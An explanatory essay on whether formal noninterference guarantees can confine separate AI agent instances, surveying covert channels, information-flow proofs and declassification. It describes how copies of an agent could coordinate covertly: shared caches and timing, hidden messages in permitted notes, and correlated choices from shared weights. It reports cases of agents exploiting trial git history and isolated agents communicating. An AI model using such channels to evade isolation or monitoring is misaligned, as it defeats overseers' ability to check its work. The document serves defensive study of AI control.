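# Can noninterference guarantees stop separate AI agent instances from coordinating covertly?

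## Separate copies of an agent and the problem of confining them

Noninterference is a security property of computer systems under which one part's actions don't affect what another part observes. Security researchers have defined it mathematically and proved that some real systems have it. It matters for AI because operators run many copies of one agent side by side and often need them not to influence one another. Whether noninterference would stop the copies from coordinating depends on how they coordinate, since two copies of one model can act in concert without exchanging any information.

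An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. A program around the model, called a harness, gives it a task, carries out the tool calls it writes, and feeds the results back until the task ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the harness and model together as "the agent", because any test of one is a test of both. Besides producing text, agents read files, browse the web and change the state of the machines they work on (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*), and something else may later read what they change.

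An instance is one separate run of an agent. Several instances may use the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but each has its own context, the text it is working from. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, notes that instances do not share memory, and that many exist only briefly, for one subtask, without knowing where that subtask fits. So two instances can be far more alike than two human colleagues and still know almost nothing about each other's work.

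Reasons to run many copies of an agent at once include speed and testing. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators give an agent the same task several times and call each attempt a trial. If the trials are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time should pass three in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make trials fail together, and that shared state can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to a body of code) left by earlier trials, although nobody had set it up to pass hints between runs.

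Operators also use one agent to check another. Jing and colleagues describe systems in which dedicated agents inspect, verify or challenge the work of others before the system accepts it. The reviewer is often another instance of the model that did the work. This review is worth little if the first instance can tip off the reviewer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to fully isolate tens of thousands of agents that it launched from July 8, 2026, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

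### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the underlying security problem. A customer runs a program, called the service, that somebody else owns. The service needs the customer's confidential data to do its job, as a program that calculates income tax would, but the owner should not get the data. Ordinary access control doesn't help, because the service is allowed to read the data. The customer needs a guarantee that the service cannot pass it on. Lampson noted that a leak is worse than a wrong computation in one respect, because it generally leaves no evidence like the wrong outputs that a faulty service produces.

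He sorted the channels through which a service might leak information into three classes. Storage channels use state kept by the operating system that the service can write and an outsider can read, either immediately or later. Files are the obvious example, and a less obvious one is the lock that stops two programs from opening the same file at once, because one program can check whether another holds it.

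Legitimate channels are those a service must use to work. Lampson's example is the customer's bill. The service's owner must receive a copy, and if the service calculates the amount, that amount can carry some of the customer's data. A strict bill format cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

Lampson uses "covert channel" for a channel that was not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load that the service puts on the machine. A program running at the same time can detect that load. The signal is noisy, but according to information theory any nonzero effect, however small, can carry a reliable message, though at a lower rate.

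The term "covert channel" has since broadened. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the criteria by which the US Defense Department judged secure computers from the 1980s, applies it to any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy. It divides these channels into two kinds. In a covert storage channel, one process writes to a location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a covert timing channel, one process varies its use of some resource, and another observes the change in response time. Most of the later literature follows this usage, so Lampson's file lock now counts as covert too.

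Lampson's remedies start by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it must not keep information within itself from one call to the next. A language model with fixed weights already comes close to meeting this requirement. An agent's memory is mostly outside the model, in the files and logs that the harness keeps, which is where the git history was.

If a program is memoryless, the simplest way to confine it is total isolation, which forbids it from calling any other program. This suffices, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. The ban includes calls on the operating system, even those that happen without the program asking, when the machine moves data to and from disk or shares out processor time.

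Transitivity relaxes the rule by letting a confined program call another program, but that program must also be confined if the customer does not trust it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and it must block every leak that passes through it.

Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. The bill is a legitimate channel, so the caller sets it, as in industrial purchasing, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. For a covert channel such as the load on the machine, the operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating extra disk traffic.

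All this assumes that we have a list of the channels. Lampson thought their number was surprisingly large but finite, and said that in any even moderately complex system there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". He treated his own examples as a sufficient list for the sake of argument.

*Kairos* (2026) presents a design that treats the agent as fully adversarial. Every effect on the outside world must pass through a small fixed set of channels for files, network and control, where a monitor decides what to let through. The guarantees assume that there are no other channels. The design also counts the link to the company that serves the model as internal to the agent, and assumes that this company does not collude with an attacker. An operator can drop that assumption by running the model inside the isolated environment. The assumption seems reasonable for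 one agent, but two instances of a hosted model both depend on the same provider, so a proof that they are separate would have to cover the provider, which the design leaves out.

Where blocking a channel is impractical, Lampson proposed limiting its capacity, the rate at which it can carry information, and accepting some leakage. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed rates above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but said that the system should, where possible, be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. These limits are engineering compromises, and they look loose today because one bit per second for a day comes to almost 11 kilobytes, or several pages of plain text.

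The fallback also has a problem that Lampson had no reason to consider. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the service and its owner with learned agents. The customer can still cap the total leak at the channel's capacity times the number of messages. Within that cap, however, an agent that reasons about consequences might choose to leak the most damaging part of the data, which an ordinary program has no reason to do. Even one bit can be damaging if it reveals whether a certain person has a certain diagnosis. The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, but the two agents can settle that without communicating if one question stands out to both of them. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, or Schelling point.

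Schroeder de Witt accepts the capacity bounds but disputes the inference that little harm follows if little information gets out. On this account, the inference holds only if the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful question, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful answer (the average number of bits needed to specify it). The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it leaves the classical reasoning intact where harm is spread thinly over a long record. It still seems worrying for copies of one model, because it is hard to think of two parties with more shared knowledge.

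### Labels and the direction of permitted flow

Deciding whether something leaked requires a statement of which flows are allowed. The standard way to write one comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data gets a security class, or label, and a relation written → defines which labels may flow to which. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the second's value, so the definition covers much more than copying. Suppose a program sets a public variable to zero only when a secret variable is zero. Anyone who knows the public variable's earlier value can learn something about the secret by looking at the public variable afterwards, even on a run where the program did not set it.

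The smallest useful case has two labels, L for public data and H for confidential data. Public data may flow into confidential places and confidential data may not flow into public ones:

- L → L, L → H and H → H are allowed;
- H → L is not.

When a program combines data, the result gets the join of the inputs' labels, which is the lowest label to which all the inputs may flow. Mixing public and confidential data therefore gives confidential data. The may-flow relation is also transitive. If A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C, so a sequence of individually permitted flows cannot result in a forbidden one.

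Suppose an operator starts two instances of the same model. Instance A reads a confidential file, and instance B writes a public report. The file is labeled H, and the join gives the same label to whatever A writes after reading it. The report is labeled L. Material may pass from B to A, but nothing that depends on the file may pass from A to B.

Engineers already apply this scheme to agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which each piece of data carries a label, the agent's context picks up the labels of what enters it, and the harness checks labels before allowing a tool call. The labels can make finer distinctions than two levels. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

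A one-way rule suits secrecy, but an evaluation needs a rule that blocks flow in both directions, because a hint from the fifth trial to the sixth does as much damage as one from the sixth to the fifth. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) calls this a separation model. The choice of policy affects whether a given path is a covert channel, since a path that breaks a separation policy may be authorised under a policy that only protects secrets. Denning's framework can also express separation by giving two instances different labels and forbidding flow between them, as might be done for medical and financial records. A grader that reads both trials then has the join of the two labels as its own label, and what it writes must not reach either instance while the trials run.

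Denning deliberately limited her model to flows along storage and legitimate channels, excluding covert channels in Lampson's sense, such as a program's effect on system load. A system can therefore follow every label rule and still leak information through its timing.

### Three routes to coordination

Instances A and B could coordinate through an unintended channel, through a message hidden in a permitted channel, or by agreeing without exchanging any message. A guarantee may rule out one of these routes but not another, so each must be checked separately against what the guarantee covers.

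Noninterference is most useful against unintended channels. A and B might share a cache, or a processor whose speed depends on what both are doing. The channel may also lie outside the operator's machines. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a short post on a finding by Anthropic, describes how some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into lasting public pages, so that agents searching the web during test runs left traces that later runs could find. ("Stigmergic" refers to the way ants coordinate through the scent trails they leave.) The test for noninterference is to hold fixed everything the operator gives to B, vary what A does, and check whether anything B observes can change. If nothing can, there is no channel from A to B. This result is reliable only if the list of things B observes is complete. Lampson's doubt applies here too, because a proof about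 an operating system does not cover a website run by someone else.

Suppose next that the operator wants A to send B a short note, perhaps to confirm that the public figures agree with the confidential ones. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the note has to be let through, and A writes it, so its wording might carry information about the file that the operator never approved. The test for unintended channels doesn't help here, because what B observes is supposed to change with what A found. The relevant questions are how much the note can reveal beyond what the policy allows, and whether a monitor reading it could tell. Security researchers call deliberately allowing such a release declassification, and hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one steganography.

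Two instances can agree even when no channel exists between them. A and B still have the same weights, and may have similar instructions. If both tend to play down the same sort of bad news, A will leave it out of its analysis and B will leave it out of the report, and an operator who compares the two will take the match for confirmation. The instances may match from shared habit, or because each works out what the other is likely to do. Noninterference can hold perfectly in either case, since changing what A does would not change what B observes. The common cause lies in training, before either instance started. To detect this kind of agreement, an operator has to run instances that really are separate, give them choices with several acceptable answers, and compare how often they pick the same one with how often instances of different models do.

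## What noninterference guarantees and how it is proved

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the definition of noninterference that most later work builds on. They defined it for groups of users and the commands they may give. In their example, if the commands that create, change and delete a file do not interfere with a certain user, that user reads the same contents however anyone uses those commands. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that it doesn't exist.

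The definition avoids part of Lampson's difficulty, that nobody can reliably list every channel in a system, because it doesn't use such a list. It needs a description of what each party can do and observe, and then it covers any path between them, including those nobody thought of. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, contrasted this with access control, which describes a mechanism for enforcing security and so gives no guidance where the mechanism proves inadequate. The drawback, according to Ryan in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, is that such an abstract definition is very remote from real implementations.

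### Deleting A's actions from the history

The definition treats a computer system as a machine with a state. An action moves the machine to a new state and returns an output to whoever took the action. The same action in the same state always has the same result. For two instances A and B, the actions are tool calls and the outputs are tool results. The machine is everything that handles those calls, including the harness, the operating system and the tools.

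Write α for a history, meaning the sequence of actions that A and B have taken so far. In Rushby's notation, purge(α, B) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a party that must not interfere with B. With only two instances, that means deleting everything A did. A does not interfere with B if, for every history α and every action b that B could take next,

output(run(s₀, α), b) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, B)), b).

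Here s₀ is the starting state, run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after history α, and output(s, b) is what B gets back from action b in state s. If A saves a file, B lists a directory and A deletes the file, the purged history contains only B listing the directory. B's next call has to return the same result after the full history as after the purged one.

Rushby describes b as an experiment that B performs to learn something about the history. If no experiment lets B distinguish the full history from the purged one, B cannot find out whether A did anything. B also cannot find out which actions A took, because two histories that differ only in A's actions become identical when purged. The equation compares only one output at a time, but it must hold for every possible history α, so comparing B's whole sequence of outputs would not make the guarantee stronger.

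The definition covers only one direction, so B can still affect A. Isolating two trials from each other requires a second equation, in which purge(α, A) deletes B's actions and A's outputs must stay the same.

The equation covers every sequence of actions A could take, whatever A's goals or abilities, so a superhuman planner can send no more information to B than a program that acts at random. This is the main reason to want noninterference for capable agents, because a monitor's effectiveness depends on how well its designers anticipated what the agent might try.

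However, the equation protects actions rather than data as such. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* gives the example of a system that generates secret cryptographic keys from public inputs. The system could copy every key to a public output and still satisfy the definition, because it has no confidential input. An operator can create the same problem by drawing the machine's boundary in the wrong place. If A's model counts as a user outside the machine, everything it writes enters as one of A's actions and the equation applies. But the equation doesn't protect what the model works out from public inputs if the model counts as part of the machine. It doesn't protect the starting state either, so if a confidential file is already there when the run begins, B could read it without any interference by A. The file is protected only if loading it counts as an action on A's side.

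Goguen and Meseguer also deliberately left out user authentication, faults, what people can infer from information they are allowed to see, and information that users get outside the system. Policies that let A reach B only through a trusted intermediary need a different purge function, which Rushby's report supplies.

### Why one run cannot settle it

Suppose a log shows that A saved a file and that B then listed a directory. Whether A interfered depends on what B's listing would have returned if A had not acted, and the log doesn't contain that run. Ryan points out that, in general, nobody can decide noninterference by examining runs one at a time, because the property requires that if certain runs are possible, certain related runs are too. If A can act and B then gets some result, B must be able to get the same result with A absent.

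Computer scientists call this kind of condition a hyperproperty. An ordinary property, such as "the agent never deletes a backup", is true or false of a single run, so one bad run is enough to show that a system violates it. A hyperproperty is true or false of the whole set of runs that a system can produce. On a deterministic machine, two runs can disprove noninterference if the second repeats the first without A's actions and B observes a difference. Proving noninterference by testing would require comparing every possible history with its purged version. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ histories, and Ryan considers exhaustive testing of a black box clearly impossible.

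This matters for supervising agents, since most supervision consists of reading transcripts or blocking individual tool calls. A transcript might reveal a channel, for example if an agent mentions finding another trial's work in the git history, but the absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that no channel exists. Label checks before each tool call also cover only one run at a time. They can still produce noninterference, but only with further assumptions about the system's architecture and what "read" and "write" actually do, as Ryan notes for access-control rules.

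### Proof by unwinding

Goguen and Meseguer's way around the endless histories was a technique called unwinding, which replaces a claim about whole histories with conditions on single steps. In Rushby's form, the person doing the proof first decides which states look the same to B. Write s ~B t if states s and t look the same to B. This must be an equivalence relation, so if s looks like t and t looks like u, then s looks like u. Three conditions then have to hold:

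- Output consistency: if s ~B t, every action by B returns the same output in s as in t.
- Step consistency: if s ~B t, and the same action happens in both, the two new states also look the same to B.
- Local respect: an action by a party that must not interfere with B leaves the machine in a state that looks, to B, the same as the one before.

The proof that these conditions are enough compares two copies of the machine that start in the same state. One runs the full history and the other runs the purged history. When the next action is B's, both copies perform it, and step consistency keeps their states looking the same to B. When the next action is A's, only the copy running the full history performs it. By local respect, this doesn't change how that copy's state looks to B, so the two states still look the same to B. This holds after every step, however long the history. Output consistency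 then guarantees that B's next action returns the same output from both copies, which is the definition of noninterference.

The proof now has to check each kind of action instead of every possible history. Two-way isolation requires a second proof of the same form, using a relation ~A between states that look the same to A. Rushby also showed that, for transitive policies, every secure system meets the conditions under some choice of relations. Two-way isolation is a transitive policy, so if no choice works, the system is insecure.

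### Two instances and a package cache

In a simple example, a machine's whole state is the set C of software packages in a shared cache, which starts empty. Instance A can fetch a package, which adds it to C. Instance B can list the cache, which returns C. A must not interfere with B.

The machine fails the purge test. After A fetches one package, B's listing shows that package, but with A's action deleted the listing is empty. The machine also fails the unwinding conditions, because no relation satisfies both output consistency and local respect. B can list the cache, so output consistency requires any two states with different contents to look different to B. Fetching a new package changes the contents, so A's action leads to a state that looks different to B, which violates local respect. Treating all states as looking the same to B would satisfy local respect but violate output consistency,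 since the listings differ.

With twenty packages to choose from, the cache has 2²⁰ possible contents, about a million, so B can learn up to 20 bits about A's actions from one listing. Listing the cache doesn't change it, so B does not interfere with A. A proof of this would be correct, but it would not help an operator who is worried about hints passing from an earlier trial to a later one.

Separate caches repair the machine. The state is now a pair, C_A and C_B. Each instance fetches into its own cache and lists only its own. Let two states look the same to B when they have the same C_B. Then:

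- B's listing returns C_B, so it is the same in both states, and output consistency holds.
- If B fetches a package, the same package goes into two equal sets and they stay equal. If A fetches one, neither C_B changes. Step consistency holds.
- A's fetch leaves C_B as it was, so local respect holds.

Exchanging A and B proves the other direction.

This repair fails if the two caches share limited disk space. Suppose the disk has room for a hundred packages, and a fetch returns an error when it is full. Two states with the same C_B are equivalent under the relation above, even if A has fetched almost nothing in the first and has filled the disk in the second. But B's next fetch succeeds in the first state and returns an error in the second. Output consistency fails because only one fetch returns an error, and step consistency fails because C_B grows in only one state. Giving each instance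 a fixed disk quota restores both conditions. Another repair is to fill one shared cache before the run and make it read-only. Both instances then see the same packages, which noninterference allows because neither can change them.

The proof applies to a model in which a fetch takes no time. If a real upstream server caches what A fetched, the same packages will reach B faster, and the system will leak even though the proof remains valid for the model. Ryan points out that Goguen and Meseguer's definition does not include time at all. A modeller can add the delay to B's output, and output consistency will then fail until somebody removes the timing difference. With capable agents, the choice of what to include in the model matters more than the proof, because an agent can measure things the modeller left out.

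### When the system behaves randomly

If a model is a user of a deterministic machine, the definition still applies when the model's output varies from run to run, because the equation covers every sequence of actions the model might produce.

The equation fails when the machine itself behaves randomly. Its scheduler may depend on unpredictable events, or one of its tools may call another language model, perhaps to summarise a web page. B's results then vary between two runs even if A does exactly the same thing in both, so the failure has nothing to do with A.

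Nondeducibility, which Sutherland proposed in 1986, was an early answer. It requires that nothing B observes ever allows B to rule out any sequence of actions by A. McLean writes the condition in terms of probability. If H is a possible assignment of values on the confidential side and L a possible one on the public side, then

p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0 together imply p(H | L) > 0.

Nondeducibility stays the same if H and L swap places, so McLean thought it described information sharing rather than information flow, and suited separating compartments better than one-way secrecy. An operator running independent trials wants roughly that kind of separation, so nondeducibility looks promising in that respect.

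Unfortunately, it tests only which confidential inputs are possible given the public output, not how likely each one is. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, describe a program that reads a confidential number. If the number is even, the program outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 otherwise, and if it is odd, the probabilities are reversed. If A is on the confidential side and B is on the public side, B reads A's bit correctly 99% of the time. The program still passes because either output could have come from either bit.

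Information theory gives the size of the leak. A channel that flips a bit with probability p has a capacity of 1 − h(p) bits per use, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the flip. For p = 0.01, h(p) is about 0.08, so the capacity is about 0.92 bits per use. A thousand uses can carry about 115 bytes, enough for a sentence or two. Nondeducibility does not distinguish this channel from one where B sees the right bit only 51% of the time, which has a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per use, some 3,000 times less.

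Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by comparing probabilities. For any two ways σ and σ′ in which A might behave, any fixed way in which B behaves, and any sequence o of things that B might observe, it requires

P(o | σ) = P(o | σ′).

Gray (1992) developed the probability theory for stating such conditions about computer systems. The program above fails because B sees a 0 with probability 0.99 when the number is even and 0.01 when it is odd. According to O'Neill and colleagues, a program that meets their version of the condition leaks zero bits, and B cannot use it to improve its beliefs about A's behaviour.

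The condition allows A's input to affect what B sees, provided B learns nothing about that input. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) discusses an encryption box that takes a bit from A, the confidential side, and combines it with a fresh random bit. It outputs 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. In any one run, changing A's bit would change the output. But the output is 0 half the time whichever bit A sends, so B learns nothing about A's bit and the box satisfies the condition.

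Gray and Syverson assume in their model that every sender and receiver is a malicious program, that all of them cooperate, and that they have unlimited computing power. They measure time in ticks of the best clock the parties share, so their definition covers timing channels. They also count sending nothing as an input, since silence can be a signal. These assumptions are close to those an operator should make about capable copies of one agent. But Gray and Syverson call the result ideal security, and say that real systems are too complex to meet it and still do their job adequately.

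Probabilistic noninterference is also hard to test for. Suppose that B outputs 1 in 51% of runs when A tries to send a 1 and in 49% when A tries to send a 0. It would take about 10,000 runs for the difference to reach two standard errors. No finite number of runs can show that two probabilities are exactly equal, so a proof has to rely on the structure of the program. O'Neill and colleagues use a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check without running the program. The rules stop confidential values from reaching public variables or outputs. They also forbid loops whose continuation depends on confidential data, because B might learn something from whether later output ever arrives. Weaker, termination-insensitive guarantees permit this leak. O'Neill and colleagues proved that every program that follows the rules satisfies probabilistic noninterference. However, some secure programs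 break the rules. No procedure can accept every secure program and reject every insecure one, so a checker that never accepts an insecure program must reject some secure ones.

*Formalizing Probabilistic Noninterference* (Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2013) uses Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, to formalize noninterference for a multithreaded language in which both the threads and the scheduler make random choices.

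A proof about a design that leaves some choices open holds for the finished system only if it covers every way of making those choices. O'Neill and colleagues consider a design for a program that reads a confidential input and then outputs either 0 or 1, with the choice left unspecified. An implementation that tosses a coin is secure, but one that copies the confidential input to the output leaks it and still conforms to the design. An operator who relies on a proof that leaves the scheduler unspecified should therefore find out how the real scheduler decides which instance runs next.

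### Senders that react to what they see

In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson published a variant of the encryption box in which the machine shows A the random bit before A chooses its own. B still receives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

If A's bits are fixed in advance, B is equally likely to receive 0 or 1 each time, whatever those bits are. B can therefore never rule out any sequence of A's bits, so the machine passes nondeducibility. But A can also choose each bit after seeing the random bit, matching it to make B receive 0 or choosing the opposite to make B receive 1. This lets A send B one bit per use without noise, and B doesn't need to know the random bit to read the message.

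O'Neill and colleagues explain that the test missed the message because it checks only whether A's inputs stay secret, and the message is never an input to the machine. The message is in the rule A uses to choose its inputs. They call this rule a strategy, and define it as a function from everything A has observed and done so far to A's next action. Wittbold and Johnson proposed a stronger condition, nondeducibility on strategies, which requires B's possible observations to be the same for every strategy A could follow. Their machine fails this condition because B can never see a 1 if A's strategy is to always send 0.

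An agent that reads each tool result before writing its next call is following a strategy in this sense. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, consider the weaker test appropriate when the confidential side is trusted not to communicate on purpose. Operators cannot assume this of a capable agent. Wittbold and Johnson's result also counts against testing a sandbox by replaying recorded lists of tool calls and looking for effects on the other side. A recorded list doesn't react to anything, so replaying it through their machine may leave no trace that B could interpret.

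O'Neill and colleagues note that the machine would satisfy probabilistic noninterference if A could no longer see the random bit. Engineers sometimes add random delays to hide a covert channel, but this example suggests that such noise is much less useful if the sender can observe it before acting.

A definition can handle strategies without handling probabilities, or the reverse. The program that is right 99% of the time passes nondeducibility on strategies, because B might see either bit whatever A does. Probabilistic noninterference handles both, provided that "ways in which A might behave" includes strategies. Gray and Syverson also let A and B randomise. They assume only that B bases its choices on what B has seen and done, and that A and B choose independently given the history so far. Two copies that drew on the same stream of random numbers would break the independence assumption,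 but merely having the same weights would not, because the definition lets A and B follow the same strategy. The definition limits influence, which McLean distinguished from mere correlation.

In some settings, reacting gives the sender no advantage. Clark and Hunt showed in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* (2008) that strategies need no separate treatment if the program is deterministic. Each fixed strategy then produces one particular sequence of actions, and the ordinary definition already covers every such sequence. van der Meyden and Zhang proved in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (2008) that the two nondeducibility tests are also equivalent for state machines without a shared clock, where A's actions can always come later than B's. Agents can usually read the time, and their harness may run them in step, so the stronger test seems the safer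 default.

### Secure parts that leak when joined

An agent's environment usually spans several machines. It might combine one supplier's sandbox with a package server, a logging service and a hosted model, each with its own security analysis. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two secure systems can form an insecure one when connected, so separate analyses are not enough to prove that the combined system is secure.

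*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-authored, gives an example with two machines, Left and Right. Left receives and sends any number of confidential messages, sending them at times it determines itself. Eventually it sends the public message "stop", then publicly announces whether the number of confidential messages before "stop" was odd or even. Right does the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

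Each machine satisfies nondeducibility. Someone who hears "odd" learns nothing about the confidential inputs, because the machine may have sent a confidential message of its own that changed the count.

When the two machines are connected, each one's confidential messages go to the other, and Left's "stop" goes to Right. Every message they exchange adds one to both counts, so the machines' own messages no longer hide anything. If no confidential message arrives from outside, both machines must announce the same answer, so if one announces "odd" and the other "even", a listener can conclude that at least one such message arrived. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues say that it isn't difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

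The fault was already present in Right, but nondeducibility does not rule it out. A confidential message that arrives immediately before "stop" changes what Right will report, and Right has no time to send another message to hide the change. McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, rules this out. It requires a machine to accept any input at any time, and otherwise resembles unwinding, extended to machines that may respond in more than one way. If two states look the same to B, then from either one the machine must respond to equivalent inputs in ways that look the same to B, produce outputs that look the same, and end in states that still look the same. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness is equivalent to noninterference.

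*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proves that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected. The proof treats a state of the joined system as a pair of states, one from each part. Two pairs look the same to B if their first states look the same to B and their second states do too. When one part sends a message, the message becomes an input to the other part. By assumption, that part responds to equivalent inputs in equivalent ways, so the pairs continue to look the same to B.

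In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) asked which connections between parts preserve noninterference. They proved McCullough's conjecture that it is preserved when there is no feedback between the parts, and gave a method of connecting parts that preserves it when there is feedback. Left and Right have feedback, since each sends confidential messages to the other. Most agent systems also have it, since a tool's response affects the next request.

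Cassez and colleagues compared versions of these properties for machines with a shared clock. Every restrictive machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, and every machine that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies satisfies the version for fixed inputs, but the reverse is false in both cases. Restrictiveness therefore stops reactive senders too, but it also rejects some machines that satisfy nondeducibility on strategies. Restrictiveness is the easiest of the three to check. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the machine, whereas the memory needed to check nondeducibility on strategies can grow exponentially.

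But restrictiveness covers only what is possible, not how likely it is. Gray and Syverson point out that a system can satisfy it and still contain a probabilistic covert channel. An operator who joins a restrictive sandbox to a restrictive package server knows that A cannot make any of B's observations possible or impossible. To know that A cannot make some of them more likely, the operator also needs a probabilistic analysis of the joined system.

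## Declassification policies for messages that must pass

Noninterference forbids any message whose content depends on protected data, and many useful messages do. If instance A reviews a report against a confidential file, its verdict must depend on the file to be useful. The same is true of a summary of the file and of the bill in Lampson's example. A system that delivers such a message to instance B fails the purge test, because deleting A's actions changes what B observes.

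Ordinary software has this problem too. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of password checking. Strict noninterference would reject every login screen, because even a failed login tells the user that the password is not the one they typed.

Declassification allows messages that must pass as deliberate exceptions under a stated policy. Someone could use an exception to extract more information than the operator intended, which security researchers call laundering.

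### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by four questions. For two instances, the answers might be:

- What information may come out? A may tell B whether a figure in the report matches the file, but not what the file's figure is.
- Who controls the release? The operator chooses which figures A checks, and B cannot add to the list.
- Where in the system can it happen? A's verdicts reach B only through one small program, and A has no other way to write anything that B can read.
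- When can it happen? B gets the verdicts only after it hands in its final report.

A policy can address one of these questions well and still fail because it leaves another open. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule limits what is released but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who requests four different digits each time can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases.

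They also propose sanity checks for declassification policies. One is that a program with no declassification must satisfy noninterference. Another, non-occlusion, is that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. They show the need for it with a deliberately naive policy that forbids a visible difference between two runs only if neither run performs a declassification. This policy passes their other checks, but it lets a program leak anything after one permitted release. An operator would make the same mistake by treating a whole session as cleared after someone approved one message from it.

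### Delimited release: only named expressions may leak

*A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, defines a policy that limits what a program reveals. The programmer marks the expressions whose values may be released, and public observers must learn nothing beyond those values.

Suppose a program c may release the expressions e₁, …, eₙ. Let M₁ and M₂ be two possible starting memories with the same public data but perhaps different secrets. The program satisfies delimited release if, for every such pair,

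eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for all i implies that c(M₁) and c(M₂) contain the same public data.

If every approved expression has the same value for two sets of secrets, the program's public results must also be the same for both. When no expressions are approved, this requirement becomes noninterference, defined by varying the secret data instead of deleting A's actions.

In one of their examples, a program may publish the average of some secret salaries. If two employees earn 2 and 3, swapping their salaries leaves the average at 2.5, so the definition requires the public result to stay the same. A laundering program first copies the first employee's salary over the second's and then publishes the average, which is 2 before the swap and 3 after it. Because these results differ, the program violates the definition even though it publishes through the approved expression.

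Sabelfeld and Myers also give a type system that enforces the property. Its main rule forbids a program from changing a variable before releasing an expression that uses it, which is what the laundering program does. They prove that every program that passes the check satisfies delimited release. The check also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the parity.

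The guarantee compares only the final results of runs that finish, so it doesn't cover timing. It cannot express a policy such as "either of these two secrets, but not both", because it treats every marked expression as released. It also ignores how hard a computation is. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a program may release the hash of a password (a scrambled version meant to be hard to reverse), and no other password has the same hash, the definition lets the program publish the password itself. The definition also ignores where the release happens, so a marked expression in code that never runs can make the definition allow a leak of the same value elsewhere. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld control both what is released and where for this sort of reason, arguing that defence against laundering has to cover several dimensions.

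To apply delimited release to an agent, an operator needs an expression whose value doesn't depend on the agent's discretion, such as "the total in the report equals the total in the file" rather than "A's opinion of the report". If the operator names A's own note as the approved expression, the definition requires only that files leading A to write the same note lead to the same note, which is trivially true, so the proof would be valid whatever A wrote.

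### Robust declassification: attackers cannot steer the release

*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, mainly addresses who controls a release. It defines declassification as robust if an attacker can't affect what information is released or whether it is released.

The paper's first example is a program that publishes a secret z if a public variable x is true. An attacker who can set x controls whether the program releases z. An attacker who can't set x but can copy another secret into z controls what the program releases. The declassification is robust if the attacker can change neither x nor z.

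The general definition compares a passive attacker, who only watches the public data, with an active one, who can also change any data the system labels untrusted and replace untrusted code. The system is robust if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one. Myers and colleagues give a type system that tracks trust as well as secrecy, and prove that every program that passes it is robust. An analyst then only has to examine what the system releases without interference, instead of considering every possible attack.

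However, that remaining examination is essential, because a program that no attacker influences is robust even if it publishes the whole confidential file every night at a fixed time.

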